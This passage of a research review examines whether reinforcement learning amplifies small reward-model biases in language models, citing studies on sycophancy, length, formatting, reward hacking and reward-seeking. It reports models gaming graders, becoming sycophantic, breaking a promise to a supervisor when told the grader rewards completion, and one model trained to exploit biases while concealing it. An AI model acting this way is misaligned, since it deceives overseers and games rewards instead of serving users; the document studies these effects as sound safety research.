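But these experiments don't show that training detects small reward gaps. The harmful responses often earned the highest ratings available from gameable users. Each round of training also used only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. If the selection pooled all users and the gameable ones gave the highest ratings, that 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the good examples. Training that weighted every conversation equally would get a much weaker signal from them.

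The ratings were also more informative than a pass-or-fail judgement. Users scored responses from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged over the likely scores to get a finer measure. A slightly more encouraging response could therefore earn slightly more reward, so the policy could move towards harmful advice in small steps. Williams and colleagues suggest that their method was good at finding such subtle changes, although it explored only by random sampling. In the maths experiment, an answer either passed or failed, so the policy could not move towards the loopholes gradually.

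A later experiment on narrow preferences found a much weaker effect. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, tested whether an outsider could detect that a company had trained a model on private documents. They planted feedback that favoured an unusual pattern, such as a sequence of emojis, when a document contained a rare marker. The planted examples made up 1% of the data.

In policies trained with PPO or GRPO, the marker made the pattern slightly more likely. A test on 100 of these policies, half of them trained with access to the documents, identified 67% of those that had access and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakened the reward model's bias instead of amplifying it.

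The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one effect was so much stronger. The therapist chatbot learned mainly from the extreme ratings, and its users' messages often invited the harmful response. The emoji pattern was unrelated to the document's content, and the researchers had matched the average rewards for documents with and without the marker. The results show that a preference can survive training on a small share of prompts without becoming a strong tendency.

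### Smaller biases in current reward models

Recent audits have found many preferences in reward models trained without deliberately planted data. Besides length and agreement, Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models scored expressions of doubt. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Their scores also depended on an answer's position and on how closely a response resembled the writing style of particular language models.

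*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI to describe such preferences in words. ARGO trains a language model to write scoring guidelines. A second language model follows the guidelines to compare pairs of responses, and the first model earns more reward when these comparisons match the reward model's.

The researchers applied ARGO to a reward model based on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The resulting guidelines favoured responses that accepted the user's premise, sounded confident and gave concrete results such as code or lists, even if those results had minor inaccuracies. Guidelines for a second reward model, based on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. They penalised unnecessary options and false claims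 to have used a tool.

These audits don't show that policies exploit the biases. Fein and colleagues measured how reward models scored prepared answers. Sodhi and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to exaggerate the preferences they found, but they didn't train a policy to check. Some of the preferences stated in their guidelines may also be inaccurate, since comparisons based on the guidelines matched the reward model about 76% of the time for the ordinary users.

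A preference for confident answers would be useful to test. A policy can remove hedges from almost any answer, so this preference should be easy to exploit if the policy hedges often. Sodhi and colleagues propose editing the guidelines, training policies against judges that follow them, and measuring how the targeted behaviours change.

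## Did the reward difference cause the change?

A trait can grow during training even if the reward model gives it no extra reward. The trait may be correlated with something else that earns reward, or the training algorithm may push towards it regardless of the rewards. The policy may also carry the trait over from another setting, or infer what its grader favors and act on that. If any of these caused the growth, the growth is poor evidence that training detected the small reward difference for the trait itself.

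### Traits that go along with something else

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait in a population changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer) shows that the same equation describes a language model in training.

Let s(x, y) be the amount of a trait in response y to prompt x, and let T be its average over all prompts and responses. An update multiplies the probability of each prompt-response pair by some factor ω. These factors average 1 under the old policy, because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The new average of the trait is therefore the old policy's average of ω times the new trait score. If the update also changes the score itself by Δs, then

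$$\Delta T = \text{average of } \omega(s + \Delta s) - \text{average of } s = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \text{average of } \omega\,\Delta s$$

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when the update favours responses with more of the trait. The last part, called the transmission term, is zero for any property of the text, since a 200-word answer has 200 words whichever version of the model wrote it.

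Suppose 10% of responses contain a list, and an update multiplies the total probability of those responses by 1.2. Lists then appear in 12% of responses, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The covariance formula for the best policy under a KL penalty is the special case where ω = exp(r/λ)/Z.

The equation holds no matter what changed the probabilities, including chance, so a close match between the equation and a training run can't show that reward caused the change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer describe the equation as accounting because calculating ω requires the updated policy.

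Suppose a small update changes each response's relative probability in proportion to its advantage. The change in a trait is then proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward, which is p(1−p)δ for a trait that is either present or absent. This holds whether the reward model scores the trait itself or something that tends to occur with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call a trait that spreads in the second way a "hitchhiker".

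Traits in their simulation spread or declined depending on how each correlated with reward. The policy was simple enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. An action's chance of earning a reward depended only on a hidden quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the reward rose along the same path in every version, regardless of how common the trait was or how strongly it correlated with quality.

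Hitchhiking can make training look more sensitive than it is. Suppose half of all responses have a good explanation, which adds 1 to a reward that otherwise has a standard deviation of 1. An opening phrase appears in 55% of the responses with a good explanation and 45% of the others. Responses with the phrase then score 0.1 higher on average, and it would take about 2,000 responses for that gap to reach twice its standard error. The gap for good explanations reaches the same threshold after 16 responses. If training makes good explanations more common and the phrase comes with them, the phrase will spread long before training could have detected the 0.1 gap.

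But in this example the phrase can't rise above 55%, its rate among good explanations, unless something else also favours it. If a trait spreads only because it is correlated with whatever earns the reward, the strength of that correlation limits how far it can spread. A small correlation can therefore explain a small rise in a trait, but not a rise from 10% to 90%.

An experiment on a real language model shows traits levelling off in this way. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that had correlated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, but accuracy on the training problems kept improving, from 16% to 63% over the run.

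Internal features can also have a transmission term, because training may change how active a feature is on the same text. To see how much this mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment and let training alter the layers in which they measured the features. Over the first three updates, selection added about 0.10 to one feature's average activity, but transmission subtracted about 0.15, so the feature became less active even though training favoured the responses in which it was more active.

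### When following a hint pays

Another experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* is about sycophancy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Except in a control group, each prompt included a user's guess, such as "My guess is B." The guess was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

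To measure sycophancy, they showed each trained model 512 new questions twice, with a different wrong guess each time, and checked whether its answer followed the guess. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, gives the average reward for copying the guess minus the average reward for picking one of the other three options at random.

| Guess is right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong guess | Reward gap for copying |
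|---|---|---|
| No guess given | 0 of 3 | none |
| 10% | 0 of 3 | −0.20 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 | +0.33 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 | +0.67 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 | +0.87 |

The reward was defined without reference to the user, yet some models became almost completely sycophantic. A policy's behaviour can therefore be misleading about what the reward model scores highly. But this result isn't evidence that training detects small reward differences, because a model that can't yet do the arithmetic earns a high reward by copying the user's guess when it is reliable.

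The models trained without guesses learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. But in one of the three runs with guesses that were right half the time, the model settled on copying the guesses, which earns only about half of the possible reward. Chance early in training probably decided which strategy the model learned. A trait can therefore become dominant even though it earns less than an alternative the same model could have learned.

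### Changes that come from the algorithm

If rewards are random, no trait has a true reward gap, so any systematic change in behaviour must have another cause. Researchers tried random rewards with Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by a contributor to the work, lists the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

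| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 24.6 |
| The answer most samples agreed on | 23.2 |
| The correct answer, with one training example | 21.4 |
| Only incorrect answers | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 19.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 |

In Qwen, random rewards produced almost two thirds as much gain as correct ones. Other popular open models, including Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, did not show the same effect. The most likely explanation is that training made Qwen use abilities it already had. If Qwen had seen some of the test problems before, better recall could also account for part of the gain.

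The limit on updates in PPO and GRPO is one way random rewards can have a systematic effect. Suppose training makes several updates on each batch, and the limit is 20% of a token's old probability in either direction. While the probability is within the limits, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards average out. Once it has risen past the upper limit, samples with a positive advantage stop contributing to its gradient, but samples with a negative advantage still push it down. Below the lower limit, only samples with a positive advantage contribute, and they push it up.

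A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches these limits at 0.08 and 0.12, so corrections can go in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72, but the upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible, so corrections can only go upward. Over many updates, this makes behaviors that were already common more common.

This matters most for traits that the base policy already shows often. If sycophancy goes from 85% to 92% during training, part of the increase could be the algorithm strengthening a common behavior. Such strengthening can't easily explain the growth of bold text from 0.37% to 22.7% of answers.

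The loss function can also change response length. The usual GRPO loss averages over the tokens in a response, which divides the response's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 300, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the short answer and 0.0033 for the long one. The short answer therefore loses probability three times as fast, and wrong answers get longer on average. Among right answers, the same division favours the short ones.

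If right and wrong answers start with the same distribution of lengths, the two effects cancel in the overall average. This follows from the covariance, because the effective advantage is A/L, where L is the length, and multiplying it by L gives back A, which averages zero within a group. The effect of the loss can therefore be obvious when right and wrong answers are measured separately, even if it doesn't show in the average length. A researcher can also remove the effect by summing the token terms without dividing by length, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer did in the experiment with users' guesses.

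A subtler effect comes from the way a model's parameters are shared among responses. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studies it with an equation modelled on one from quantitative genetics. If training takes a small step in the direction that raises reward fastest, average log-length changes at the rate

$$\sum_k \mu_k\, r_k\, z_k$$

plus nothing else, to first order. Here k runs over independent directions in which the parameters can move. The numbers r_k and z_k measure how strongly reward and log-length vary along direction k, and μ_k measures how much a step in that direction changes the policy's responses. The simple covariance between reward and length has no such weights.

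Because the sum is weighted by μ, length can rise even when longer answers score lower. Suppose two directions have weights μ of 10 and 1, and products r_k z_k of +0.1 and −0.3. The products add up to −0.2, so longer answers earn less on average, but the weighted sum is +0.7, so the first training step makes answers longer. *Steepest Paths First* calculates this weighted sum from models before reinforcement learning and compares it with their answer lengths early in GRPO training. The weights explain why standard gradients favour longer answers, and why changing the prompt and the token budget can reverse the trend.

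Chance can also affect what a model learns during training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on rewards from 0 to 9 that the model chose for its own answers. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, with two versions of the request for a score. After 600 updates, some models claimed human-like feelings, some wrote about loving the universe, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". The untrained model had always identified itself as Qwen, but the trained ones gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

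Self-chosen rewards are unusually unstable because the scoring changes as the model does. An ordinary reward model stays fixed, so its runs should be more similar. Still, anyone who had seen only one of the 60 runs could have made up a plausible explanation of why the rewards led to that result.

### Traits carried over from another setting

A policy can also learn a trait on prompts where the trait greatly increases reward, then show it on prompts where it doesn't. Suppose a joking tone raises reward by one standard deviation on 5% of prompts and makes no difference on the rest. The average reward difference over all prompts is then 0.05 standard deviations. If the policy adopts the tone everywhere, someone who measures only the average will conclude that training amplified a tiny preference, although the cause was a large preference on a few prompts. The spread of goblins beyond ChatGPT's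 Nerdy personality is probably an example.

Some traits spread much further beyond the rewarded behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained models, including Olmo-7b, in settings where they could earn reward by cheating. In some runs the models also began to behave badly in separate evaluations. Those evaluations played no part in the reward, so a difference in reward for behaving badly in them can't have been the direct cause.

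Longer training can have side effects of this sort without any cheating. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think differs from OLMo-3-32B-Think only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites earlier work which found that remarks about possibly being in a test appear roughly twice as often in the newer model's output. There is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers would favour such remarks. If they tend to occur in careful reasoning, they may have increased because the reward favoured that reasoning. The model may also have picked up the habit on tasks that look like tests.

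### Policies that work out what the grader likes

The remaining explanation applies to more capable models. A policy that knows it is in training could guess what the reward model or other automatic grader rewards, and write accordingly.

Such a policy would need much less evidence for each bias. Suppose a reward model has ten minor biases, each worth 0.1 standard deviations of reward, and a policy shows each trait in 10% of its responses. As in the earlier example, training needs about 4,400 responses to detect one of these gaps. Now suppose that in 10% of its responses the policy reasons about the grader, guesses all ten biases correctly and gains a full standard deviation. This gap is ten times larger, so training needs about 44 responses to detect the advantage of reasoning about the grader. The policy could then exploit an eleventh bias that was described in its training data but never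 rewarded. That bias would be amplified because of the policy's prior information about reward models, so its amplification wouldn't show how small a reward difference training can detect.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To test for it, they fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks, that presented a grader's preference as fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a trick.

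Each measurement used two copies of a model. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks, and the measure of reward-seeking was

$$\text{share of comprehensions in the first copy} - \text{share in the second copy}$$

Both copies had read about both styles, so familiarity with one style can't explain a difference between the copies. Other pairs set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, and some didn't include the grader.

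The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three choices of style, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader. Their preference between two authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, so the models weren't simply becoming more obedient to whatever the documents described. The strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

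In a second test, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its level before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore a better guide than either percentage alone.

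They also checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour on list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to cheat. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a smaller increase for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned.

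These results show that a belief about the grader can change a model's style even when the style earns no reward, but not that any known reward-model bias grew this way. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits reward-model biases and conceals that it does so, but its developers deliberately trained it to do this.

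The closest evidence from ordinary training comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with awareness of a grader, the models showed less of certain habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and earned less reward in the same environments. Awareness of the grader was therefore one cause of some amplified habits. It wasn't the only cause, because making the training environments look more like real use also changed some of these habits but had at most a modest effect on awareness.

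In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the trend seen in o3. This means that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but a single failure to reproduce the trend on a different model doesn't refute the result for o3.

Differences in the variety of training tasks might explain the discrepancy, since more varied training favours reward-seeking in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. The variety needed for reward-seeking to dominate in that model follows a scaling law, forming a nearly straight line when plotted against reward-seeking's starting rate on logarithmic scales. Nobody has yet shown that variety accounts for the difference between o3 and Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces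 Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models, and they intend such measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

### Which cases survive

Most of these objections don't apply to the growth of answer length on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues used PPO throughout, and answer length depended on which reward model they used, so the algorithm can't be the whole cause. Their policies were versions of Llama-7B, which is unlikely to have inferred what its reward model scored highly. Hitchhiking is harder to rule out, because longer answers usually contain more detail and comparing rewards at equal length doesn't fully separate the two. But even if length itself was the cause, the within-prompt correlation of 0.72 means that this case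 wouldn't show detection of a small reward difference.

The evidence that a reward difference caused the change is weaker for the spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' chat assistant. Lists became common with only three of the five reward models, which may reflect differences between the models or chance during training. Without a measured reward gap for lists, we can't tell whether lists themselves earned the reward or accompanied something else that did. The evidence is weaker still for the rise in repetitive translations that Pang and colleagues observed, which may have been drift.

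Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for bold text and lists by adding pairs that differed only in formatting, so the origin of those preferences is clearer, though some of the growth would probably have happened without the added pairs. We can't attribute the change in GPT-4o to a reward difference, because OpenAI changed several things at once in that update and published no measurements that could separate their effects.

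The best evidence of causation comes from runs with paired judges. The algorithm's own effects occur in both members of a pair, so comparing them largely removes those effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the expected difference in sycophancy in all 20 pairs by 250 updates, though the judges' preferences may have been strong. Kim and Choi had a much smaller signal, and in two set-ups the shift disappeared when they removed only the difference between the judges' scores. But the changes were slight, and the preference for an animal must have spread through the model's shared parameters, since the lists never concerned animals. None of these cases combines a gap known to be small, a large change in behaviour and a control showing that the gap was the cause.

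Such a study would need several comparisons with an ordinary run:

| Change to the ordinary run | If the trait still grows |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the rewards among responses to the same prompt | The algorithm or chance contributes |
| Adjust the scores so that two responses differing only in the trait get equal rewards | The trait goes along with something else, or one of the other causes is at work |
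| Make this adjustment on one group of prompts only, and measure the trait there | The policy may be carrying the trait over from other prompts |

Researchers could test whether the policy is reasoning about the grader by keeping the rewards fixed and using synthetic documents to change what the policy believes about them. If the trait changes to match the new belief, the policy is acting on what it thinks the grader rewards.

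Each comparison also needs repeated runs. With three ordinary runs and three altered ones, the trait would be higher in every ordinary run than in every altered one by chance once in 20 experiments. With five of each, that would happen once in 252.

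## Are the exploited biases simply the cheap ones?

The best-documented amplified biases favour long answers, agreement with the user, lists and particular words. A policy needs little knowledge to produce any of these. If training amplifies only traits of this kind, these cases are weak evidence that it would detect an equally small reward difference for a trait that is hard to produce. But "cheap" can mean several things, and a trait that fits one meaning often doesn't fit another.

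### Four parts of the cost

The cost of expression has four parts that researchers can measure separately:

- Base rate is how often the base policy already shows the trait.
- KL cost is how far the policy must move from the base policy to show more of it.
- Skill is how often the policy succeeds when it attempts the trait.
- Coverage is how many prompts a single change to the model serves.

Raising a trait from a share p of responses to a share q requires a KL divergence of at least

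$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Multiplying this by λ gives the penalty in units of reward. For a trait that follows a bell curve, such as length, raising the average by k standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least k²/2. The table applies these formulas to four traits. The base rates for agreement and the pet word are illustrative. Lamparth and colleagues measured the accuracy figure for a small Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

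| Trait | Base rate | KL cost of a noticeable rise | Skill | Does one change serve all prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Every response has a length | 0.5 (one standard deviation) | Little | Nearly |
| Agreement | 30% | 0.09 (to 50%) | Little, because the user supplies the answer | Yes, but it lowers reward on some prompts |
| Pet word | 0.1% | 0.88 (to 20%) | Little | Nearly |
| Factual accuracy | 56% | 0.09 (to 76%) | Much | No |

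Using the pet word takes little skill, but the word is rare, and increasing its use requires about ten times as much KL divergence as increasing agreement. Factual accuracy is common and requires little KL divergence, but it takes knowledge that differs from question to question. Its KL figure of 0.09 also assumes that the model has a 56% chance of being right on every question. If the model instead always gets 56% of the questions right and the rest wrong, there are no correct responses to reinforce on the questions it gets wrong.

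Whether training exploits only traits that are easy to produce depends on which kind of difficulty matters. A low base rate doesn't always prevent amplification, since planted preferences raised bold text and lists by similar amounts even though bold text was initially over 70 times rarer.

### An easy reward against a hard one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models on difficult maths problems. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, and the other half was for an arbitrary trait that was easy to produce, such as a negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution.

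| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers before training | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Negative answers after training on both rewards | 99.9% | 100% |
| Problems solved within four attempts, before training | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| After training on correctness alone | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| After training on both rewards | 2.6% | 4.1% |

Base rate can't explain why negative answers took over, because correct answers were more common at the start. If the smaller model solved 14% of problems within four attempts, at least 3.5% of its individual answers were correct, which is at least five times the initial share of negative answers. Skill and coverage are better explanations, because adding a minus sign requires no mathematical skill and works on every problem.

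Low KL divergence doesn't obviously explain why these biases are exploited either. In separate 300-step runs, each with a single reward, the easy traits moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did. But a policy that has fully learned a trait will have moved further than one that has half learned a harder trait, so these figures reflect how much each policy learned as well as how much divergence the trait requires. The per-token figures can also mislead when answers differ in length. With a reward for brevity, answers shrank to about nine tokens, compared with over 300 for correctness. Even at 23 times the divergence per token, a nine-token answer has less total divergence than a 300-token one.

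Li and colleagues also reduced the share of the reward that went to negative answers. At 10%, the larger model no longer learned the trait, but the smaller one still came to give almost only negative answers. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation helps explain this. When every answer in a group is wrong, a negative answer gets 0.1 and the others get 0, which produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The bonus was small on the reward scale, but on hard problems it was often the only difference between answers.

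The same thing can happen with a much smaller reward. *OrderGrad* (2026) describes a GRPO run that gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.2 for length, with the full penalty at 3,072 tokens. Cutting 300 tokens from an answer therefore gained only 0.02, yet the run ended with poor performance and collapsed outputs. When the answers in a group were all right or all wrong, length alone determined their advantages.

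For an easy trait, the exact size of the reward may hardly matter. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard maths competition, by less than half a percentage point. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. In a smaller model, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness dipped.

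These results support the view that training exploits the biases that are easiest to learn, but the view that it detects small reward differences can also explain them. Once training has detected a reward gap, it may keep strengthening the trait until something else stops it, so a weight of 0.5 can have the same final effect as a weight of 1. Apart from the length penalty in *OrderGrad* and the 10% bonus for negative answers, the rewards in these experiments weren't small on any scale.

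Training can favour what is easy to learn even when it rewards only correct answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short GRPO runs improved accuracy greatly under strict grading, which requires a set answer format, but only modestly under lenient grading. The internal features that grew stronger as reward rose mostly responded to line breaks, headings and the boundaries between steps. The models had mainly learned to present answers they could already work out. But a correct answer in the wrong format lost the whole reward, so the reward difference for formatting was also large.

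### Choosing among existing behaviours

If training mostly amplifies what a model can already do, then pretraining largely determines which traits are easy to learn. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested this by pretraining models from scratch, so that they knew where each behaviour came from. The pretraining data included maths solutions in three recognisable formats: two styles of code, from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose, from OpenMathInstruct2. They then used PPO to reward correct answers to school maths problems.

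Within the first pass through the problems, the models usually settled on one format and nearly abandoned the others. It wasn't always the format that was most common at the start. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but ended up almost exclusively using the TinyGSM style, which was the more accurate of the two.

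The models didn't always settle on the most accurate format either. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model started with a similar mix of formats but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its overall accuracy dropped. A 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, although prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in prose. If so, it settled on the format with the most room to improve.

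With a stronger KL penalty (λ = 0.01 instead of 0.001), the small model still answered mostly in the TinyGSM format but kept some prose answers.

*Echo Chamber* shows that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours from pretraining, but not how small a reward difference can decide the selection. Zhao and colleagues didn't control the difference in accuracy between formats. Some of the convergence may not have depended on reward. During reinforcement learning, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM also settled on one style of quotation mark for code comments, though the style doesn't affect the answer.

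### One change for many prompts

Coverage matters because training combines evidence from different prompts more easily when the same change to the model helps on all of them. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that such changes can be remarkably simple. They took the total change ΔW that reinforcement learning had made to each weight matrix and split it into a sum:

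$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-1 matrix, the simplest kind of change, and σ_i gives its size. The researchers kept only the largest term for each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the original model. Across 13 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered an average of 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. Models trained by imitating examples needed many more terms.

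This figure compares final accuracies, so it can overstate how much of the improvement the simplified model keeps. If training raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and the simplified model scores 89.1%, it keeps 99% of the trained model's accuracy but only 91% of the gain.

A rank-1 change can also produce different behaviour on different prompts, because its effect depends on how strongly the model's internal activity matches the direction v. A model has many weight matrices, each with its own change. Reasoning seems to take much skill, yet a few simple changes can improve it. A trait that looks difficult to a person may therefore be easy to strengthen through training if the model already has most of the ability.

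Cai and colleagues measured only reasoning performance, so a weak stylistic bias could lie in the parts of the update they discarded. Researchers could test this by applying the same simplification to a model with a known amplified bias.

When two features earn exactly the same reward, training still tends to favour one of them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The training mazes had no other objects, so an agent could use either colour or shape to recognise its goal. Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Across 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

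An agent's earlier training also affected what it learned later. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, agents learned less about the second object's new feature. A trait can therefore fail to grow because the policy already has another way to earn the same reward.

The maze experiments show what training favors when rewards are equal, but not how large a reward difference would override the preference for shape. The agents were also small image-processing networks, so their preference for shape may not have a counterpart in language models.

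### Learning speed and transfer

Two toy models explain how a trait with a smaller reward gap can overtake one with a larger gap. In *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward competes with solving the task directly. Skill at each approach improves with use, and the rate of improvement is that approach's learnability.

Suppose one approach initially earns 0.05 more reward than another, but every 100 updates of practice add 0.01 to the first approach's reward and 0.03 to the second's. With equal practice, the second approach catches up after 250 updates and then earns more. In real training, though, the model may already be using the first approach in most responses by then, leaving the second with little practice.

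*Physics of RL* also includes transfer, in which practice on one task improves performance on others. Suppose one trait raises reward by 0.1 on one task in twenty, and another raises it by 0.02 on every task. If the base rates are equal and the second trait relies on the same change in every task, it is reinforced four times as strongly on average (0.02 against 0.005), although its largest reward difference is a fifth as big.

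Geodesic uses a simpler model with a fixed set of actions, where each update is proportional to an action's probability times its advantage. In its example, an honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average and a hack that always works earns 1. Suppose the policy fails 80% of the time and earns nothing, makes an honest attempt 18% of the time and hacks 2% of the time. The average reward is 0.164, so the pushes are

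$$0.18 \times (0.8 - 0.164) \approx 0.114 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.02 \times (1 - 0.164) \approx 0.017$$

Training reinforces honest attempts nearly seven times as strongly as the hack, even though they earn less reward. Once honest attempts have replaced almost all the failures, the average reward is slightly above 0.8, and further training favours the hack. With exact updates, the action with the highest reward always dominates eventually. A short run can therefore suggest that only easily produced traits grow, even though a longer run would also amplify the trait with the larger reward advantage.

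Neither model has been fitted to a language model. *Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that practising one approach never helps the other. A reader also objected that it leaves out the effort of acquiring a skill.

### What happens when developers remove a bias

If training always exploited the largest available reward gap, removing that gap should make the trait with the next largest gap more common. This pattern would suggest that training is sensitive to differences in the size of reward gaps, at least among traits that are easy to express.

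*Reward Bias Substitution* seems to report this pattern. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens in some of their GRPO runs, and they ran each version four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
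| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Both changes were statistically significant, but the change in sycophancy was not. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence.

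The experiment doesn't show that training moved on to the next-largest reward gap. It didn't measure a reward gap for confidence in the policy's answers, and confidence didn't rise without the penalty. The penalty could have raised confidence directly, because hedges add tokens. At 8 points per 100 tokens, leaving out a ten-token hedge gains 0.8 points even if hedging doesn't affect the reward model's score. This reward model had only a weak preference for length, so the penalty did more than cancel an existing bias and created a strong new preference for short answers.

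The paper's mathematics supports this simpler explanation. In its linear example, responses follow bell curves and the original reward increases by c for each unit of length. Removing that preference changes the average of another trait by

$$-\frac{c}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{other trait})$$

The covariance is calculated under the base policy. The formula doesn't include the reward for the other trait, so that trait changes only because it is correlated with length. If confident answers tend to be shorter, a preference for shorter answers also makes answers more confident.

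Removing a bias could still help training detect others by reducing the spread of rewards. If length accounts for half of the variance in reward, removing its effect makes every reward gap that is independent of length about 1.4 times as large relative to the remaining spread. But this didn't visibly help in experiments by Singhal and colleagues, where training failed to raise the reward on two of three datasets after they discouraged length.

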